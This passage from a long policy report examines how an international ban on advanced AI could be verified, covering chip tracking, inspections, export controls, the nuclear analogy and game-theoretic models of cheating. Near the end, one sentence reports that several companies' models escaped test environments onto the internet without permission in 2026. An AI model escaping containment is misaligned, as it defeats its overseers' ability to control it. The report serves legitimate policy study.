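| 100 | 289 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 |

The authorities would start with the clusters that could break the limit soonest, which are also the easiest to find. They would register clusters of every size except the very largest before those clusters could finish a forbidden run. But this schedule conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that the authorities would still be looking for the smallest of these in the second year.

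New chips are easier to track than old ones because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that advanced chip factories need. Gwern Branwen had pointed to this kind of bottleneck years earlier. Under the draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered facility. The parties could also cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead. But China is developing its own chip industry, so the bottleneck may not last.

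### From a complaint to the use of force

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. A dispute could go through these stages:

1. A party that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the other has five days to explain.
2. The council can order an inspection of the suspected site. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
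3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up its chips, or call for sanctions such as trade restrictions and visa bans.
4. As a last resort, a party may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the hardware.

The council can act only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Baruch objected to the United Nations veto in 1946 for the same reason. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but lets a 15-member council order inspections by majority vote. This would remove the veto, but a great power is less likely to join an agreement that lets other countries outvote it on access to its secret sites.

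Scher and colleagues rely on each power's own intelligence service to make up for the veto. A party could also use force without the council's prior approval, since the council would review the attack only afterwards. The parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival has bombed its data centres.

Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but inspectors then lost track of its enriched uranium. After an attack on a data centre, inspectors could similarly lose track of the remaining chips if the owner moved them and refused further inspections.

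The draft would also be harder to leave than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. North Korea kept its nuclear facilities when it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce, but a state that refused to give up its chips would at least warn the others of its intentions.

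### How inspectors would check compliance

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what their owners are doing with them, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed the available methods a year before the draft treaty. The table combines its findings with those of Scher and colleagues. All the findings are expert judgements, since nobody has yet run a verification system like this.

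| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Who bought chips, and how many | Smuggled or secretly resold chips |
| Inspections | Whether a site has chips, and how many | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Satellite images | Clusters of more than about 10,000 chips, from their buildings, power lines and heat | Most smaller clusters |
| Electricity data | Sites that use very large amounts of power | Small clusters, and the difference between computing and other heavy industry |
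| Monitoring on chips | A chip's location and some of what it does | Older chips without it, and chips that a state has tampered with |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and forbidden research | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |
| Intelligence services | Secret state projects | Small projects, and some work inside military sites |

Large computing clusters are easier to detect than small ones, partly because they use so much power. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. A cluster of that size needs large transmission lines, which are visible from space. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out on any electricity grid. A site that uses a lot of power may also have a legitimate purpose, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters to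 make sure nobody has turned them into data centres.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. An inspector who knows how many chips a factory made can ask where each one is, but nobody has a list of hidden buildings. Sales records are therefore useful even for small clusters. Tracking works only if the records are accurate and the count begins before many chips go missing.

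Once inspectors had found the chips, they would also have to check how they were used, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a legal one. A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could check the log by repeating a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. They would then add up the chip time that the log left unexplained. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a forbidden run. In a centre ten times as large, they would have to account for more than 99.9%.

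Limiting the connections between chips is a simpler check. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while those that answer questions with a finished model send out little more than text. So inspectors could divide a data centre's chips into small groups and restrict the data that passes between groups. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and without showing inspectors any code. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described, though inspectors would still have to enter the building.

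Mechanisms built into the chips could also monitor them. A chip can show roughly where it is by responding to signals from several servers around the world, because the delay before each response limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip signs its responses with a secret digital key, so a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that resist a competent state to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they want human inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

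Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people may be essential to the most advanced work. Governments could interview those people and notice if many of them left their jobs at once. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI undetected.

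The draft therefore obliges governments to protect whistleblowers and to offer them and their families asylum. A large secret project would need many engineers, and any who feared ASI would have a strong reason to speak. But the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than a decade before defectors exposed it, and an AI project might need to stay secret for only a few months.

All these checks assume that training is the dangerous step. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research to bring ASI much closer. Models have improved a lot since then. If a model can already do much of the research, inspectors also have to monitor what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting a training run.

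### Better algorithms and scattered training

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take 3.7 × 10²², and sixteen chips could train it in 67 days instead of five years. The technical staff could lower the limits, but each time there would be more clusters to watch, and eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

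The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. They might work for many years without being perfect. If the compute needed fell by a tenth a year instead of two thirds, then after 20 years 16 chips would still need about seven months to match a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Sudden advances are a greater danger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in a 2017 paper by eight researchers. By itself it reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

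Spreading a training run over several sites also weakens the limit. A hundred sets of 16 chips have the same total capacity as one cluster of 1,600, which could finish a forbidden run in 18 days. Scattered chips take longer because they exchange data over slower connections, but researchers are reducing that delay. The draft counts all chips working on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are, and forbids research that would make scattered training easier.

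The rule bans such a run but does not help inspectors detect it. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread training across scattered sites rather than use one large one, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. This would raise the cost of the system and make accurate records of chip sales more important than satellites, which are best at finding the large clusters a cheating state would avoid.

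### What a national ban could do

A government could forbid AI research at home without waiting for a treaty. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a law against publishing new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies. The figure is a guess, but the law would probably have a large effect, because advanced AI research depends on salaries, investors and expensive equipment, and few companies would spend billions of dollars on illegal research.

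The remaining 0.1% of the 70,000 people who attend AI conferences is 70 people. Seventy scattered researchers without large clusters could do little if progress requires thousands of chips, but they might be enough if it requires only one more idea like the transformer.

American law would treat the parts of such a ban differently. Congress has broad power to regulate business and already requires a licence to run a nuclear reactor, so it could probably limit large training runs. If the government took anyone's chips, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. But a rule against publishing or teaching an algorithm would restrict speech. American courts rarely let the government block a publication in advance, and the 1996 encryption ruling treated source code as speech.

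The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about the design of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government got a temporary court order blocking publication, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the right to free speech.

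Scher and colleagues list other laws the government could use. It can order inventors to keep a patent application secret. It can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, which requires a licence. Many people in American AI laboratories are foreign citizens, so this rule could apply to much of the field.

Secrecy would probably work less well for AI than it did for the bomb. In 1946 almost everyone who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the American government or its allies. The main methods of AI are in textbooks and public papers, and thousands of people in private companies know the rest. A secrecy law could slow the spread of new results but not withdraw those already published.

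No American law can oblige another government to ban AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A national ban would therefore give its supporters some time, but they would need to use that time to bring in other countries.

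National laws would still matter under a treaty, since only domestic police can search most private buildings for chips. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an AI treaty would need a similar law. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework.

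### Chip export controls as a test of denial

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are the best available test of whether one country can keep another from getting the means to build AGI, and many chips have got past them. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 62 clusters of 1,600 chips, each able to perform 10²⁴ operations in 18 days.

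*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, describes several ways around the controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would go. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations that wanted to use restricted chips through cloud services, without importing any. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing these examples, so the court case and the Reuters review are better evidence than their summary.

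Chip smuggling is a somewhat unfair test of a treaty, because the Chinese government now has no duty to enforce American export rules and its companies want the chips. Under a treaty, the government would have promised to find and register them. But American inspectors could not confirm from Nvidia's sales records that China had registered them all. If China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, the inspectors could not tell whether that was nearly all of them or less than a third. Continued smuggling makes a later agreement harder to check each year.

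The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building advanced models. In January 2025, more than two years after the controls began, DeepSeek released R1, which competed with leading American systems on many tasks. Dodge and Hochberg believe that its makers almost certainly trained it partly on the output of Western models. Chinese companies might have been further ahead with all the chips they wanted, so R1 does not prove that the controls failed. Miller had the same difficulty in measuring the effect of nuclear sanctions.

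Governments can also make companies under their jurisdiction stop offering finished models. In June 2026 an order from the American government led Anthropic, which develops Claude, to suspend two of its models. The case is weak evidence that a government can stop rivals abroad, who can keep working on their own models. A suspension also does not erase what the developer's staff have learned.

### Uranium, chips and code

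Scholars and executives have often compared AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, both proposed an international agency like the IAEA for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, replied that the two technologies are too different for such an agency to work well.

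The table compares the features that matter most for detection.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Civilian uses of the ingredient | Few | Many, across the economy |
| How long a hidden stock stays useful | Decades or more | A few years |
| What people can copy | Designs, which are useless without the material | Finished models, which are ready to use |
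| Main builders | Governments | Companies |
| Outward signs | Radiation, enrichment plants, test explosions | Power use and heat of large data centres |

Chips resemble uranium in that few places produce them and inspectors can count them. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so counting objects and watching buildings on a large scale is possible. Unlike plutonium from the 1960s, which can still make a bomb, chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a government that hid 1,600 of them would have to keep replacing them. Wiesner's problem of hidden old stocks would therefore shrink with time, as long as inspectors controlled new production.

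Finished models are much harder to control, because a model is a computer file, and once someone has copied it, no inspector can be sure of finding every copy. Models can spread more like the encryption program PGP than like nuclear weapons, though running a large one still takes powerful chips. A ban therefore has to stop models from being trained rather than rely on removing them afterwards.

Inspectors would also have less to observe with AI than with nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that others could observe, while a bystander cannot see AGI at work. Seismologists in other countries can record the tremor from a nuclear test, but a country could finish training an AGI without any outward sign.

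Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, carried a Russian translation of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that makes similar comparisons: nuclear material is easier to trace, governments control nuclear weapons, and nuclear technology has fewer uses than AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also describes AI's general usefulness as a fundamental difference.

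Private ownership makes control harder in some ways. Companies have shareholders who want profits, and many companies can lobby against a ban. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules for them. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. It adds that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful model.

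But private companies may be easier to inspect than armies. Companies announce their large data centres, apply for building permits, and employ people who change jobs and talk about their work. Coe and Vaynman found that inspection threatens a state less when civilians own the plants. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI sites probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear once governments saw the military importance of ASI. If so, waiting would make AI more like the nuclear case, where secret government sites make inspection hardest.

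### The sceptics, and the question of political will

Dodge and Hochberg consider serious verification of AI "almost impossible". They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and help plan a phishing attack, and that an inspector counting equipment could not tell the difference. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans certain uses of AI, but a weaker one against the 2025 draft, which limits chips and training. Inspectors can measure both to some extent.

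They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. China is behind, so it would gain from an agreement that slowed the United States. The Soviet Union did cheat on the biological weapons treaty, but that treaty had no inspectors. The draft AI agreement would put Chinese and American inspectors in each other's data centres. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that China would hide the important work, and estimates of chip smuggling suggest that it would have enough chips to try.

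Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, software, talent and cloud computing for as long as possible. They cite estimates that the Western advantage could last five to ten years. The plan does not need China's consent, but it needs the same chip tracking as a treaty, which by their own account works badly today. It also gives China no reason to stop its research, because the restrictions would apply whether or not it stopped.

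The *Foreign Affairs* essay is less hostile to an agreement but doubts that the nuclear system is a good model. It argues that in many cases superpower pressure or the cost of a bomb did more than international institutions to stop weapons programmes, and that the system could do almost nothing against a determined government that could withstand the pressure. It also argues that AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. In 2026 several companies reported that their models had got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission, but these incidents caused no large-scale harm.

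Supporters of a ban largely agree that politics is the main obstacle. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, but that it would take "substantial political will". Most of the technical methods they surveyed need years of development, so at first governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would agree to this if they understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. Dodge and Hochberg think the conflict between the United States and China goes too deep for that. They point out that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did not act.

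Political will affects how much inspection is possible, because a government will accept more intrusive inspection if it fears the technology more. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the number of inspections allowed each year was all that separated the United States and the Soviet Union on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered two or three, the United States wanted about seven, and they never agreed. Later that year they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal.

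Governments could make a similar start with AI by limiting only the clusters that satellites can find. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to a ban that begins with American and Chinese disclosures about data centres. But if a rule covered only clusters of more than 10,000 chips, a cluster of 9,000 could still complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Such a rule would restrain the largest companies, which work in the open, much more than a government that wanted to build ASI in secret.

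## Whether a secret developer would gain: models of cheating on an AI agreement

A government that could hide a forbidden AI project would still have to decide whether the project was worth the risk. Unlike a hidden warhead, a hidden AI project has to succeed before rivals discover it and respond, and its makers then have to control what they have built. The argument against prohibition assumes instead that the last developer to stop wins. Since 2013, researchers have used mathematical models to work out when a developer would gain from racing or cheating.

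### A race in which careful teams lose

One of the earliest models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so every team wants to finish first. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

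A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own skill or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety s by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

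The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four races.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher μ, because skill then matters more than haste. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for arms control, because inspectors would show each government how far its rivals had got. If the agreement then collapsed, the race could be more dangerous than it would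 have been without inspections. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

Teams in this model can't stop, so we can use it to test a promise to be careful, but not to test a ban directly. Suppose the two bitter rivals with μ = 1 both promise complete safety. Each then has an even chance of success, worth 0.5, twice the 0.25 it would get in the race. If one secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82, its best choice, it gets 0.544 and its honest rival gets 0.33. The cheat gains only 0.044 because its haste endangers it too. If discovery would restart the race, then by the inspection game's formula the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.044/(0.044 + 0.25), or about 15%.

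### What the developer believes about the danger

A developer's expected gain from cheating depends on the probability it assigns to losing control of its own AI. Suppose a developer values success at 100 and loss of control at −400. If the chance of losing control is 20%, the expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400, which is zero. A developer that believes the chance is 5% expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400, or 75, and goes ahead.

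The developer acts on its belief, whatever the true risk is. If the true chance of losing control were 50%, building would have an expected value of −150, but a developer who believed it was 5% would still build. Many experts hold beliefs in that range. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these payoffs, that risk would not deter anyone who put it at exactly 5%.

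If Anyone Builds It, which supports a ban, argues that an informed government would not want to cheat. It suggests that people who expect cheating imagine a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It concedes that some government might be reckless enough to take that bet, but argues that the real odds are far worse. It points out that nuclear states have not used their bombs in ways that would lead to their own destruction.

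But experts disagree about the odds, and no government can test them safely. The payoffs also differ between governments. A government that expects a rival to win, and values that outcome at −100, will compare building with −100 rather than zero. If it thinks the rival's project will go safely, it will accept up to a 40% chance of losing control of its own project.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning of this kind from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025). During the Cold War, some Americans said they would rather be "dead than Red". *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials who thought like this would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

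The number of developers also matters, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers could build ASI and each has an independent 10% chance of underestimating the danger enough to try, the chance that at least one tries is 65%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a leading model, so the relevant number is much smaller, at least while training needs many chips.

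Better safety research makes any single project less dangerous, but it also increases the incentive to cheat. If it lowers the chance of losing control from 20% to 5%, the expected gain from building rises from zero to 75. A ban that relies on fear of losing control may therefore become harder to maintain as researchers learn to control AI. This would matter less if the new confidence were justified, because the ban would also be less necessary.

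### How long rivals have to respond

If a government does think ASI is worth having, its gain from cheating depends on how far it can get before the others act. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model around this response window. In the model, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months, and one is six months behind the other.

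The follower progresses by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. While the leader keeps working, most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than six months.

A simplified version with steady research shows why. Suppose the leader stops when it is 10 points ahead. At first the follower gains 0.34 points a month from its own research and 1.33 from diffusion, which closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. At that speed it would draw level in six months. But by the time the gap has fallen to 5 points, diffusion brings only 0.66 points a month, and the total speed has dropped from 1.67 to 1. If a is the speed of the follower's own research, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and G the gap, the time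 to catch up is:

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

With these numbers, the follower catches up in 12 months. Gan's full version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also gives 12 months when 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. He calculated that share from the 6-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group.

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years each country has 16 times the compute and could do research four times as fast. A follower that starts cheating then would reach the leader's level in 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between them is the same as on the first day. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs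 to restart its own programme after learning of the breakout, which is zero in the main example.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races ahead, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Compared with both pausing, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it is not caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is, because the race resumes. Deterrence therefore requires at least about a 32% chance of timely detection (0.7/2.2).

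Inspectors who have 12 months can reach 32% slowly, but they have to work harder if they have less time. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, because that is all each gains from a pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
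| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the window falls below 6.89 months, which pushes the cost above 1.5. From then on, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections.

A 32% chance of detection is a low standard for a technology that might be decisive. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. If the leader wanted to cut that to 10%, inspectors would have to find violations six times as quickly. At the start of the pause, this would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

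### What changes the date

The inputs are illustrative, as Gan stresses, and small changes to them move the date a long way.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The response takes one month to begin | Month 14.8 |
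| The response takes two months to begin | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because only 4.2 months of the 36-month pause remain and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could overtake it.

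Cheating is hardest to deter when rivals are closely matched. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, though the pause could start if monitoring cost half as much. This result is discouraging for the United States and China if they are converging.

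The shrinking window depends on Gan's assumption that both countries keep adding chips throughout the pause. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the parties cap chip production. If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink during the pause. It would also be longer than 12 months from the start, since Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity is enough to raise it to 13.3 months. So a limit on new chips may do more for a long pause than extra inspectors, though it would cost chip makers and their customers a great deal, which the model leaves out.

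Verified safety research helps in this model because it makes a pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8% and leaves the payoff for cheating unchanged. This assumption favors the agreement, since a country that cheated could keep whatever safety knowledge it had gained. That would make cheating safer too, so the agreement might gain less than the extra 6.6 months in the table.

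The word "decisive" also rests on the model's assumption that a follower wins by overtaking the paused leader. In the same calculations, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader but still loses the race, because once ahead it has nobody to learn from, and at equal capability its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. Even if the leader doesn't restart until the pause ends on schedule, it is still first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower therefore gains from cheating only if it can do something important with a temporary lead.

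A cheating leader would not have that weakness, since it starts ahead and has more compute. Gan derives the follower's window but assumes that the leader's is 12 months. If the leader's window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of progress at full speed is enough to win, the date moves forward to month 12.4. The model therefore covers the leader less thoroughly than the follower, although the leader is more likely to win a secret race.

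Gan also leaves out false alarms and the security risk of inspection that Coe and Vaynman described. In his model, a country can buy as much monitoring as it likes with money alone. A real government might refuse access long before the bill reached 1.5, which would bring the date forward or prevent an agreement. Gan used the AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all its output.

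### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Cheaper and faster detection would help an agreement more than almost anything else in that table. In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie examine one way to achieve this. Each AI chip would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing. Governments could use this processor only to verify compliance, or also to block forbidden work.

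Their test of stability is simpler than Gan's. An agreement that holds is worth 1 to each of two rival blocs. Winning a race is worth V, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win, neither side gains by cheating as long as:

V × (1 − d) × w < 1

With V at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement is stable unless the first cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. If V is 2, the limit falls to 56%, so even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. If d then rises to 33%, the limit is back at 75%. When d is more than 1 − 1/V, which is 33% for V = 1.5, no head start is large enough to tempt anyone. (The report itself gives this threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from its own condition.)

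Aarne and Petrie argue that chips that only report would usually keep w closer to 50% than chips that block. If chips only report, each side keeps its own computing power, without having to join a shared project or hand over its chips, and can use it as soon as the other is caught. If chips enforce the rules, a government that secretly gets around them can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in responding shortens the agreement's life from 18.9 months to 10.9.

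Chips that enforce rules could also help a government that cheats. The chips would need regular software updates that the main powers approve together, and would shut down without them. A government that had already freed its own chips from these controls could refuse to approve the next update and disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the life of the old software, but then a few governments might secretly extend it for themselves and escape stricter rules.

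Chips that only report have a different weakness because they would leave both sides with large amounts of unrestricted compute. If one side withdrew, an extremely fast and dangerous race could follow. Fear of that race might keep both sides in the agreement. But if a few hours of forbidden work could produce a decisive advantage, detection would come too late, and only chips that blocked the work would help. Aarne and Petrie did not think such a quick advantage plausible in 2025.

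Aarne and Petrie's condition is probably too favourable to agreements, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Suppose V is 1.5, d is 10% and the first to cheat has a 70% chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 0.945, less than the 1 from complying. If defeat is worth 0.4 instead of zero, cheating is worth 1.053, and the agreement fails. They acknowledge that their assumption errs in this direction but expect their general conclusion to hold.

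A country that is ahead may also see little reason to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning should the race continue, and V is 1.5, it gains by signing only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 17%. The country that is behind could offer concessions to make joining worthwhile.

### How much the winner would get

All these results depend on the size of the prize, and people who think ASI would be decisive expect the prize to be enormous. In June 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to race for a lead over China. He thought it could then use part of that lead to make AI safe and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. AI could speed up its own development, so a lead of a few months might grow into one that no rival could close.

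To dominate another nuclear power, the winner would probably have to neutralise that power's nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even ASI would struggle to overcome countermeasures against such attempts. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons gave it no decisive advantage over a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a secret lead in AI might be worth less than its owner hoped, though nobody has experience of ASI to judge by.

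Leads may also be short. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He concludes that countries should not give up safety rules for an advantage that rivals will soon erase. His figures cover released systems, which competitors can study and copy. A secret project would reveal much less, although spies might steal its work. A small gap in test scores could also matter a great deal if the leading AI were about to start improving itself.

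Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to build ASI is not worth the risk, even if winning would bring a real advantage. They see three dangers. A country that starts a race may lose it. The race may cause a war, because AI is hard to count and each side may misjudge the other's strength or fear that it is about to fall permanently behind. Developers in a hurry may also lose control of ASI, in which case neither country wins. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on China not attacking before the United States succeeds, and on the American government using its lead to improve safety.

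The danger of war affects the value of cheating as well as racing. A government that gets close to ASI in secret may provoke an attack if its rivals find out, and its chance of being attacked rises with its chance of success. None of the formulas above includes this risk.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the race has begun. They find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to ASI, and they note that the American government has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. They think much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials, and that this talk could push China into one. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Still, if China is not racing, an American government that assumes it is may provoke it to start.

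### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

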